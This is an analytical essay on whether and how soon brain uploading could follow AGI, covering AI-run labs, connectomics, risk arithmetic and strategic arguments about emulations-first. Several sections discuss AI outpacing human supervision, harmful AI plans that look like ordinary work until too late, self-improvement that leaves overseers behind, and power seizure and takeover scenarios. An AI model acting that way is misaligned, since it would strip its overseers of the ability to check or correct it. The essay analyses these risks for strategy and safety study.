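AI systems can already run some biology experiments. Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instruments and completed over 11,000 experimental steps. Earlier, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the laboratory could match the best human results in experiments with DNA and similar molecules, without human intervention. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes AI agents that used laboratory robots to test their designs, learned from the results, and found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets.

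Working around the clock does not make these systems reliable. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the researchers behind A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, later had to correct their paper. In a project described in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for robots at Ginkgo Bioworks. It included so many reagents that it called for a negative amount of water. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but a mistake in an animal experiment can waste months.

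The successes are also in molecular biology, where a robot can test many small samples at once and get results quickly. None of them involved training an animal, recording its brain for weeks and then scanning it. They are good evidence that AI can speed up some of the work emulation needs, such as measuring proteins, but much weaker evidence that it can speed up the rest.

Practical delays can also obscure how fast AI works. In one protein engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed, automation reduced the work from 6–12 months to six months, including shipping delays. The project's researchers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Better logistics could therefore have saved this project more time than a smarter AI.

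AI has made faster gains in mathematics and software, largely because it can test most of its ideas on a computer. Software can check a proof without any experiment, and a changed program can be rerun immediately. Even within biology, Hebenstreit and colleagues found much larger speed-ups for computational work. One AI system reportedly completed a cycle of computational research in about eight hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks, while a robotic chemistry system took 72 hours instead of 120 to make 20 compounds. AI should also speed up the fitting of brain models, but only once researchers have the necessary data.

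### AI in brain mapping so far

Brain mapping is the clearest opportunity for AI to help, since proofreading the maps requires a huge number of small judgements about images. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, adapted a Wellcome Trust estimate for one mouse brain and put imaging at five years, automatic tracing at two and proofreading at 7 to 15. If AI made proofreading instant, imaging would still take five years unless laboratories used more microscopes.

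In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The Wellcome Trust had estimated that it would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons credits the improvement to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and Google's PATHFINDER. Only PATHFINDER is an AI system, so AI accounts for just part of the improvement. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain this way.

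Measured savings on finished maps are smaller. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that learned from earlier human corrections and then joined neuron fragments in the male fly map. It did the equivalent of four person-years of work on a kind of project that typically needs 50 to 100. More recently, Google Research used artificial neuron shapes to train its tracing software, which reduced errors by 4.4%. The company estimates this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, about 3,400 person-years would remain.

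General-purpose models are not yet good proofreaders. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images of places where software might have wrongly split one neuron or merged two. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 57% and 76% on mouse and fly tissue, where guessing would score 50%. Smaller models trained on hundreds of thousands of expert decisions scored about 90% to 95% on a larger test. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the general-purpose scores may already be out of date.

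The trained models did worse on unfamiliar species. When Li and colleagues trained models only on mouse and fly tissue and tested them on human tissue, the best scores were about 85% for wrong splits and 77% for wrong merges. Even a score of 95% might be too low for mapping a human brain. Proofreaders made about three million edits to the FlyWire map, or about 22 per neuron. At that rate a human brain would need almost two trillion edits, and getting 5% of them wrong would leave more than 90 billion mistakes.

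Tracing neurons is probably the step AGI would shorten most. Human experts already know how to do it, their past corrections provide training data, and each decision takes little time. Current AI is speeding up brain mapping but still needs people, while AGI could by definition make the judgments that people make now.

### Cases the formula misses

The formula assumes that people would direct AGI at emulation, but they may have little commercial reason to. The LessWrong analysis estimates that an early emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, compared with about $200 for a senior human worker, and that AI would be cheaper still. Companies that wanted cognitive work would therefore buy AI. Research on brain disease would produce some of the same tools, but it might not require scanning a whole brain. If serious work on emulation began ten years after AGI, and other research contributed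 nothing in the meantime, the gap would be ten years longer.

Governments could also forbid the work, perhaps because the procedure kills the patient or because the copies could suffer. A worldwide ban would lengthen the gap by however long the ban lasted, while a ban in one country might only move the research elsewhere. Strict limits on using AGI for research would leave emulation legal but keep *k* close to 1, so the 37 years of work would still take nearly that long.

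A catastrophe could end the research altogether. If the chance of that were 10%, an estimate of 10.4 years would apply only to the other 90% of cases. An average over all cases would be meaningless, because in 10% of them uploading would never be developed.

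## Risk analysis: what could go wrong between AGI and uploading

A catastrophe during the gap could end emulation research. People could also lose control of AI, lose their influence over society, or come to depend on whoever owns the technology. Companies might sell imitations of people as uploads. The length of the gap matters most for dangers that grow each year and that uploading would remove, but few of these dangers meet both conditions.

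### AI that nobody can supervise

AGI might think so much faster than people that they could not check its decisions before it acted. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that superintelligent AI could run hundreds of times faster than people, and that nobody can control something they can neither understand nor predict. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Such a system would have reasons to improve itself, which would leave its overseers further behind.

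Human decision-making would not speed up along with the technology. Forethought imagines the past century's events squeezed into ten years, in which case the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

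People can supervise systems that act faster than they can think. Stock exchanges do this with trading programs by automatically halting trading when prices fall too fast. But a price crash is easy to recognise, whereas an AGI's harmful plan might look like ordinary work until it was too late. AI tools could help supervisors recognise such plans, but someone would have to supervise the tools too.

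### Whether uploads could keep pace

Andregg offers uploading as the solution. In his announcement about the fly, he wrote that an upload could "run faster than real time and keep up with AI", since transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. The upload would also keep the person's values, memories and relationships. People could take part in superintelligence themselves instead of hoping that a few companies' opaque systems turn out well.

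A fast enough upload would be formidable. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To the emulation, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to fall.

The comparison between transistors and neurons is misleading, though, because a computer needs a huge number of operations to reproduce each moment of a brain's activity. Suppose the model updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds. To run at *N* times human speed, the computer has to finish each update in

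100/*N* microseconds.

The LessWrong analysis *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes about 20,000 AI chips per emulation, each handling 4.3 million neurons and needing about 11 microseconds per update. Running at human speed allows 100 microseconds per update, so even with no communication between chips, the emulation could run at most about nine times faster than that. Communication lowers the maximum to the fivefold limit given earlier. Adding chips would reduce the work each one has to do, but at 100 times human speed an update would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

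Specialised hardware or simpler models of neurons might raise the limit, but AI would benefit from better hardware too. An upload running at five times human speed would still think 20 times slower than an AI it supervised that thinks 100 times faster than people. It would also be outnumbered, because the 20,000 chips it runs on could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

Faster thinking may not be enough anyway. In the email *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He pointed out that anyone of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper could act as a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation. Finney (1997) replied in *Re: Genius dogs* that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. He suggested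 testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on hard Mensa problems.

Nobody has shown that Finney was right, and his argument is weaker for exceptional people, since a fast copy of a great physicist might achieve a lot. Bostrom's point does not help the uploads much, because a supervisor needs to understand what a program does, and someone can follow a program on paper without understanding it. The quality of an AI's thinking can also improve. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that machines could think tens of thousands of times faster than people even before they think any better.

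Uploads could try to keep up with AGI by enhancing themselves. But small chemical changes to the brain already alter personality, as the LessWrong analysis points out, and making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change. The more an upload changed, the less confident anyone could be that it still had the original person's values. Andregg promises both speed and familiar values, which may be hard to combine.

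A more basic problem is that uploads may arrive too late. If people lose control of AI in the first year or two, uploads that arrive a decade later will not help them. If people are still in control by then, they will have found a way to supervise AI without uploads. Uploads could still be useful if people had kept control by holding AI back, because uploads working as fast human supervisors might make it safer to relax the limits. Otherwise, I do not expect uploading to remove this danger.

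### People whose work is no longer needed

People could lose their influence even if every AI did as it was told. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

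If AI did all this work more cheaply, governments and businesses would have much less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Competition would make the shift to AI hard to refuse. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals.

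One obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could make the problem worse, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

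Aguirre puts more emphasis on what companies want. He argues that they are racing to replace workers because this could give them a large share of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output, far more than they would get from AI tools that help people work.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out that people would notice what was happening, organise and resist. He expects conflict, and possibly a sudden social upheaval that begins before the most advanced AI exists, because people would react to what they expect it to do.

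Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments with advanced AI might be able to stop protests before they start. Their reply is more convincing for the later years than for the early ones, when governments still need people to pay taxes and follow orders. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early in the gap, but people might see little reason to resist then. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only as AI takes over the last tasks.

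Uploading would probably leave people with even less economic leverage. At the LessWrong analysis's estimate of $40,000 an hour, running one upload would cost about $350 million a year. An upload would need computer chips instead of food and housing, and AI companies also want those chips. If the upload could not pay, the owner of the chips could switch it off and run something more profitable.

The cost of running an upload might fall a great deal. The LessWrong analysis cites an estimate that matching the brain's thinking could take about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed emulation needs. Nobody has shown that engineers could compress an upload that much without changing the person, but if they could, it would cost about $40 an hour to run. It could then be cheaper than a professional who charges $200 an hour, although AI would probably be cheaper than both.

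Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a world where fast, copyable uploads do nearly all the work and some biological people live at the margins on investment income. If AGI came first, uploads would more likely join biological people at the margins than push them there.

Uploads might keep some political influence if governments let them vote. But one person could be copied a thousand times, and if each copy had a vote, whoever paid for the copying could buy an election. Governments would need new rules before uploads could vote safely, and biological people would have good reason to oppose rules that were generous to uploads.

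### Control over who can upload

Even AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could be dangerous, because the owners could use it to seize power. Forethought lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main challenges of AGI. Aguirre describes how this could happen without a coup, either if a few companies absorbed so much of the economy that they effectively took over governments, or if governments took over the companies and gained the same power.

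Whoever controlled AGI would probably control uploading too, since they would own the AI that completed the neuroscience and the computers that ran the uploads. At first they would have to turn almost everyone away because those computers could run so few uploads. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario forecast that the world would have computing power equal to 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. Using this figure, the LessWrong analysis calculates that all of that computing power could run about 5,000 uploads, and 1% of it could run 50.

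In the same forecast, the world's AI hardware grows about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued and uploads still needed 20,000 chips each, it would take about 17 years to build enough chips for everyone alive, even if AI used none of them. Better software could shorten that time considerably, but in the early years somebody would have to decide who went first. They could sell places to the highest bidders or give them to loyal supporters.

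The terms on which people are uploaded could matter more than their place on the waiting list. Whoever ran the computers could pause, copy or alter an upload, and the upload could not simply leave. Kulveit and colleagues identify the ability of officials and soldiers to refuse orders as one of the main checks on governments, and this control over uploads could weaken it. A ruler with a copy of an official could keep changing it until one version obeyed. A ruler who uploaded himself could also stay in power after his body died.

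A contract signed beforehand might offer little protection. Chalmers raised a similar problem about reconstructing people from records, pointing out that our successors may not want to bring back everyone who ever lived. One could leave money in an interest-bearing account to pay them, but he doubted that today's financial system would still matter after an intelligence explosion.

Uploading would not remove this danger and could make it worse. Forethought's proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and starting work now on the rights of digital beings. Work on these rights takes years, so a longer gap could help if power were still widely shared after AGI arrived. Legislatures would have more time to decide what rights uploads should have before anyone owned one.

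### Imitations that pass as uploads

AGI could probably imitate a person convincingly from their records long before anyone could emulate their brain. The imitation would cost no more to run than other AI, and a company could sell it as an upload.

The harm from an imitation of a person would depend on what someone gave up for it. A widow who talks to an imitation of her late husband may be mistaken about what it is, but her mistake does not harm him. A man who refuses cancer treatment because he expects to live on as an imitation could lose years of his life. A company might destroy its customers' brains in a scan that it could not turn into an emulation.

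Many people would probably be willing to believe in such a product. Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number of people already describe AI models as close friends, and that societies need time to develop defences against new kinds of manipulation. This confusion arose easily with Eon's fly, and the Carboncopies Foundation blames some popular science outlets for drawing the wrong conclusions from how the demonstration looked. A grieving family would have a much stronger personal reason to believe than most people had with the fly.

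Behaviour alone is a poor test of an upload, partly because the testers know too little. A family can check only the memories it shares with the person, and an imitation may have learned these from the family's photographs and interviews. Private memories would distinguish an emulation from an imitation much better, but only the person knows whether the answers are right. The developer could also keep adjusting the model until the family was satisfied, which would make the family's approval almost useless as evidence.

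Even a perfect score would cover only the situations tested. An imitation of a woman might reproduce how she spoke about her divorce but lack anything that would make it react to a second divorce as she would.

Behaviour does not settle whether a system is conscious either. Chalmers wrote that we have no "consciousness meter". His argument that an upload would be conscious depends on replacing each part of the brain with a part that does the same job. An imitation built from records has no such parts, so the argument does not apply to it, although it might still be conscious.

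Chalmers also predicted that most people would stop doubting that uploads are conscious once their friends and relatives had partly uploaded and were behaving normally. He thought that denying their consciousness would come to seem like denying the consciousness of another ethnic group. He is probably right about how people would react, but a good imitation that wasn't conscious would behave normally too, and people might accept it as conscious for the same reason.

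A better behavioural test would rely on information the imitation could not have learned. Before the scan, the person could seal the answers to 20 questions about things they had never recorded or told anyone. If an imitation had a 10% chance of guessing each answer, it would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting at least half right. A good emulation should do much better. This test would expose many fakes, but it would not show that the upload was conscious or that it would still resemble the original after a year.

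The hardest cases would mix the two methods. A company might scan a brain badly and use AI to fill in whatever the scan missed. The result could combine real memories with a personality that the AI largely guessed. It might pass the sealed test, and nobody knows how to measure how much of the original person it contains.

During the gap, every supposed upload would be fake, so a regulator could ban companies from selling them. Once real uploads existed, someone would have to distinguish them from imitations, which would still be far cheaper. People would then have a real alternative, but the danger from imitations would remain.

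### Which dangers grow with the length of the gap

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

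If a state risk is the same every year, the chance that the disaster happens at some point during the gap is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*,

where *r* is the yearly risk and *T* is the length of the gap in years. A one-off risk *p* when AGI arrives would be the same for any *T*. The chance that at least one of the two disasters happens is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)^*T*, if they are independent. The table uses a yearly risk of 2% and a one-off risk of 20%, which are only illustrations. The first three lengths come from the earlier formula for the gap, and the last is the top of the range without help from AGI.

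| Length of gap | State risk, 2% a year | Step risk | At least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 years | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 10.4 years | 19% | 20% | 35% |
| 20.4 years | 34% | 20% | 47% |
| 52 years | 65% | 20% | 72% |

Shortening the gap from 10.4 years to 5.4 lowers the total risk from 35% to 28%. Halving the step risk without shortening the gap lowers the total to 27%. If hurrying made AGI's arrival more dangerous and raised the step risk from 20% to 30%, the total risk with the shorter gap would be 37%, higher than the 35% with the longer one.

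The yearly risk could fall or rise during the gap. If it began at 2% and halved each year as people learned to manage AI, the total would stay below 4% however long the gap lasted. If it began at 0.5% and rose by half a percentage point each year, the total would be about 7% after five years and 24% after ten.

*Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting for advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. We cannot infer from this how large the state risks would be once people were living with AGI.

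Loss of control looks mostly like a step risk, because people would face much of it when they first gave powerful systems the freedom to act. But AI would keep improving during the gap, and each much stronger system would be another step. If companies released one every year, the risks would add up much like a state risk. A seizure of power is also most likely around AGI's arrival, when one group might have a large lead over its rivals.

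Gradual disempowerment is a case in which the yearly risk rises, because people would have less leverage each year. It would not stop when uploading arrived, so ending the gap sooner would not limit the total risk. False uploads would also harm more people in a longer gap and could continue after it.

New weapons are a better example of a danger that grows with the gap and shrinks when it ends. Forethought and Aguirre warn that advanced AI could make mass-casualty weapons easier to develop, and people would face that risk every year of the gap. An upload could not catch an engineered virus, and it could keep backups in several places. It would still need electricity and working computers, so a war could kill it too. Each year of the gap would also add deaths from age and disease.

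Shortening the gap would therefore mainly help people who would otherwise die before they could upload. It would do much less to keep AI under control, and it would not stop a small group from deciding who gets to upload.

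## Strategic arguments: whether emulations should come first

If emulation arrived before AGI, there would be no gap. Around 2010, some AI safety researchers argued that this order would also be safer, because copies of trustworthy people could help build AGI. Bostrom replied that it would put humanity through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Which side is right depends mostly on how likely people are to manage AGI without help from emulations. The question matters less in practice now that AGI looks likely to come first by decades.

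### The case for emulations first

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made the early case at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority believed emulation would allow a safer path to AGI. The participants were a small, self-selected group, so the poll is weak evidence that they were right.

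Salamon described three ways in which emulations could help.

1. People already know a lot about human psychology. They could choose good candidates for emulation, and design institutions that reward good behaviour, before the technology arrived.
2. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would help them to monitor later and less humanlike AGI.
3. Emulated researchers could do much more thinking for each unit of computing power. They could try to understand how an AGI works before building it, instead of relying on brute force.

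The last idea depends on the fact that computers get faster while human brains don't. As computers improve, people can build more powerful AI by trial and error without understanding it any better. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presented joint work with Shulman, Salamon cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. This trend wouldn't apply to emulated researchers. If computers became twice as fast, the researchers would think twice as fast too, so they would have the same amount of computing per hour of their own time as before.

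Emulations would still need a lot of computing power. By the estimates in the previous section, all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run only enough uploads to do the thinking of about 25,000 people, even if the chips did nothing else. Emulations would have to run on far less computing power before they could supply the abundance of thought that Salamon described.

Salamon also argued that emulations could make an arms race less dangerous. She said the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the nuclear bomb. If the leader in an AI race were as far ahead and could run emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 years of subjective time to work on safety.

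Salamon didn't expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. Someone might also alter emulations until they no longer had human values, or one group of copies might take over. In the talk, the possible end points were totalitarianism, human extinction, and a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion. She thought emulations would probably improve the chances of a good outcome, but she was much less sure that anyone could make them arrive first.

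### Why the 2011 workshop advised against hurrying

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 summit. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the workshop's report. The participants gave a roughly 14% chance of a "win" if AI built from scratch came first. Even so, their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. They acknowledged that the exercise had many shortcomings.

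Their deciding consideration was timing. Work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and they thought this would make a good outcome less likely.

This does not contradict Salamon's case, since someone can believe that emulations should come before AGI and also that both should come later. The distinction between order and timing matters because speeding up emulation research certainly makes emulations arrive sooner, but it changes which technology comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive at nearly the same time.

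### Bostrom's two transitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted three supposed advantages of emulations. We know the strengths and weaknesses of human minds, but not how they would respond to enhancement. An emulation might inherit human motives, but only if the copy were very accurate, and people can be selfish and cruel. Emulations might lead to superintelligence more gradually than AI would, but he saw no clear reason to expect this.

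He objected mainly that emulation would not remove the need to deal with AI. AI need not follow the design of a brain, so mature AI would be more powerful than emulations. If emulations came first, the world would have to survive their arrival and then that of AI. If AI came first, emulation would later be obsolete for almost everything except preserving individual people, so its arrival would add little danger.

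Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe when biological people manage the arrival of powerful AI by themselves. Let *e* be the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *b* the later risk from AI when emulations are there to help. The total risk with emulations first is

*e* + (1 − *e*)*b*.

The second term includes (1 − *e*) because AI can cause a catastrophe only if the world has survived the emulations. Emulations first is the safer order when this total is less than *a*, which means that

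*b* < (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 20% and *e* is 10%. If emulations cut the risk from AI to 15%, the total risk is 10% + 90% × 15% = 23.5%, which is worse than 20%. Emulations would have to cut the risk from AI to about 11% to make up for the danger of creating them. The table keeps *e* at 10% and varies the risk from AI.

| Risk from AI without emulations (*a*) | Break-even risk from AI with emulations (*b*) | How much emulations must reduce the risk |
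|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.1% | By 44% |
| 50% | 44.4% | By 11% |
| 86% | 84.4% | By 2% |

In the last row, every outcome that the 2011 workshop would not have called a win counts as a catastrophe. For someone that pessimistic, almost any help from emulations would justify the extra transition. Bostrom reached the same conclusion without numbers. He thought emulations would probably make the arrival of AI safer, but that the total risk was very unclear. In his view, developing emulations first looked attractive only to someone "quite pessimistic" about biological people's ability to manage AI.

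The argument also depends on the reason for the pessimism. If people would fail to control a superintelligence because they were short of time, fast emulated researchers might help a great deal. If nobody can control one, however long they prepare, then *b* is about as high as *a*, and creating emulations only adds another danger.

Bostrom also makes this comparison from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which gives no special weight to people alive now. Someone who mainly wants to avoid dying might prefer whichever order makes uploading available soonest. That could be AI first, since Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could upload people if its development went well.

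### Whether emulations would make AI safer

In the 2017 paper that listed three routes to AGI, Eth answered that *e* is probably small and that emulations would make *b* much lower than *a*. To align an AI built from scratch, researchers would have to specify values such as fairness in a form the AI could use. Eth thought a well-made emulation would already have such values. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies, and small errors in the copy might not matter because brains tolerate small disturbances.

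Eth also considered a sudden takeover by emulations unlikely, because the world already had seven billion beings with human-level intelligence and none had taken over. But none of those people could make a million copies of themselves, and emulations could multiply quickly if neuroscience were the last requirement to arrive. *Superintelligence 27* similarly questions whether emulations would arrive any more slowly than AI.

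Eth's argument for a low *b* is that emulations of intelligent and ethical people would be the best team to build AGI. They could think faster than biological researchers, improve themselves more easily, and give an AI more feedback about human values in the same amount of time. Eth argued that if such a team could not make AGI safe, biological people would be even less likely to do so. The argument is plausible, but it depends on having enough time between the two transitions, trustworthy people to upload, and coordination among the emulations.

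Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead whose emulations ran 100,000 times faster than people, giving them 50,000 years of their own time to work on controlling AI. Current hardware is estimated to limit the speedup to fivefold, which would give them two and a half years. Better hardware might raise that limit, but emulation would not automatically provide the extra time.

High speed would also help less with experiments. If training an AI system took three months, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 250 years of their own time for the result. Bostrom thought controlling AI depends more on insight than on trial and error, so this might not matter much. His view is harder to defend now that much of what researchers know about AI safety comes from testing trained models.

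Emulations could also speed up careless work on AGI. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2011 workshop, one commenter argued that researchers working on safe AI would gain no advantage over others unless they controlled most of the emulations, which he thought unlikely. Another replied that a small lead might be enough, and that whoever dominated emulation would have no strong reason to rush into AGI. The second commenter may be right about the incentives, but his optimistic scenario involves one group gaining power over everyone else.

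Eth expected the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because most people would prefer to upload someone more ethical than themselves over someone less ethical. Public debate about who should go first might help. But the public could choose only if it controlled the technology, and a company or government that owned it might value loyalty or skill over kindness. Eth acknowledged that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves, and that market competition could outweigh any preference for ethical candidates.

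A hundred trustworthy emulations could not prevent a careless group elsewhere from building AGI unless they could persuade it to wait or had the power to stop it. Eth hoped that emulations from different cultures would work out together what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The answer would be valuable, but groups that expected to lose influence might reject it.

### Copies that are willing to die

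In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He described this as a way for emulations to coordinate extremely well, but it is also one of the main reasons to fear them.

The advantage comes from being able to copy and delete workers freely. A company could save an emulation at its most alert and productive moment, start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman thought this could multiply productivity several times over. The company could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted, unlike emulations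 that cared about their own survival, which would resist.

Competition could then determine which emulations survive. As long as an emulation earned more than its computer cost to rent, someone would profit by making another copy. Wages would fall until they barely covered the rent. At that point even a slightly more productive group could outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refused to work this way might be unable to pay for the computers they run on.

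A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thought that the economy might double every few weeks. If two countries started out equal, their economies doubled every month once they allowed superorganisms, and one of them waited a year, the other's economy would by then be about 4,000 times as large. Few governments would keep a ban that left them so far behind unless their rivals had one too.

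A ruler could use the same methods to produce loyal officials. Shulman proposed testing copies in staged situations, choosing one with the right loyalties and copying it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. Officials would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time, before its views could change. There might be one police officer for every other resident. Shulman pointed out that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

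Emulations could also enforce a treaty on dangerous technology, including AGI. Two governments that distrusted each other could send joint teams of emulated inspectors, with copies loyal to each side. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, but they could send only short, public messages, making it hard to leak secrets. Regularly restoring them to an earlier saved state would erase their memories of what they had seen. This is the most concrete answer to the coordination problem in Eth's argument, but it requires minds that accept frequent deletion, and governments could misuse the same minds at home.

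Robin Hanson thought Shulman greatly exaggerated how far this would go. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observed that shared values hold small groups together much better than large ones, in both biology and human organisations. Keeping every copy identical would also make the copies less productive, because those that adapted to different jobs would do them better, and it might be impossible to merge what they had learned. Property rights, contracts and trade could produce most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

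Hanson's reply is more convincing about companies than about police forces. A company that never let its workers adapt would lose to more inventive rivals. But a dictator who wanted obedient guards would give up some inventiveness to get them, and would need only one reliable type of guard. Hanson himself acknowledged that coordination can bring huge gains in war. Contracts would not help much either, because the ruler's copies would be the ones enforcing them.

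### Corruption and computer security

Even a carefully chosen person might behave badly as one of the first uploads. Bostrom warned that it would be hard to predict how someone would act after entering a radically strange environment, gaining superhuman intelligence and having a chance to rule the world. Nobody has been in that position, so a history of good behaviour is limited evidence. Staged tests would help, especially since the testers could restart the upload with no memory of previous tests. But a clever upload might still suspect a test, and the testers would also have great power.

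At a 2019 workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation, its chairman, Randal Koene, asked what would happen if a single bad actor uploaded and became all-powerful (Wiley, 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and has funded work on AI safety, suggested that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might give it some other advantage, in which case competition would reward emulations that were highly capable but not quite human. He also doubted that emulation would help people keep up with AI, arguing that little could have been done to keep horses competitive with cars.

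Emulations could also be victims. *A world of competing human emulations* includes the objection that people could run private servers full of emulations and abuse them without anyone noticing. Modern democracies are stable partly because citizens could rise up against their rulers, but emulations trapped on a server could not. Governments might therefore gradually stop defending emulations' rights.

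The safety of emulation would depend heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could keep control of their computers' processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves could easily take it. For example, an emulation that could break into other people's computers could run copies of itself there, and each copy could help to break into more.

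Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. Scans of more people would then be ready to run at the start, so copies of a few people would be less likely to dominate.

Both suggestions could reduce *e*, but slow computers would take away the main advantage that Salamon and Bostrom saw in emulations. Emulations that run no faster than people are less likely to seize power, but they gain no extra time to prepare for AI. Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured developing emulation openly, with free software, if the computers that run it can be kept secure. Openness would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it would also shrink the lead that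 was supposed to give a careful group time to work on safety. Because some of the advantages that different writers have claimed for emulations conflict, a plan to develop emulations first can't count on all of them.

### Hanson's world of emulations and Baum's criticism

Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives some reasons for optimism about a world of emulations. In Eth's summary, Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more rational, more patient and less error-prone than most people today. With less confidence, he expects them to be more law-abiding and trustworthy, better coordinated, and better prepared for big disasters. He estimates that they might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. These qualities would all help in building AGI safely.

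Companies would mostly copy emulations of productive workers, who need not be kind, so selection for profit could remove the ethical advantage that Eth hoped for. Eth also noted that Hanson's world would be much more competitive than ours. Companies racing to build AGI might neglect safety to avoid falling behind.

In Scientific American, the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that Hanson was too optimistic in expecting some biological people to live on income from investments. Baum thought that much smarter uploads would find a way to take that income, and that biological people would die out unless the uploads chose to support them. Hanson could answer that emulations would need property rights to protect themselves from one another, and so would have reason to keep the legal system. But they could protect their own property without protecting that of biological people. Societies have often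 enforced contracts reliably among some people while denying rights to others.

Baum also questioned whether the uploads would be a worthy replacement. If they were not conscious, the world could lose everything that makes life worth living, however productive they were. In Hanson's scenario, the uploads would live in a few giant cities, and Baum thought a few large bombs could kill them all.

Baum concluded that the balance of risks was unclear. He saw a case for delaying the research that leads to uploading until people better understood whether it was a good idea, although he noted the research's benefits for medicine and other fields.

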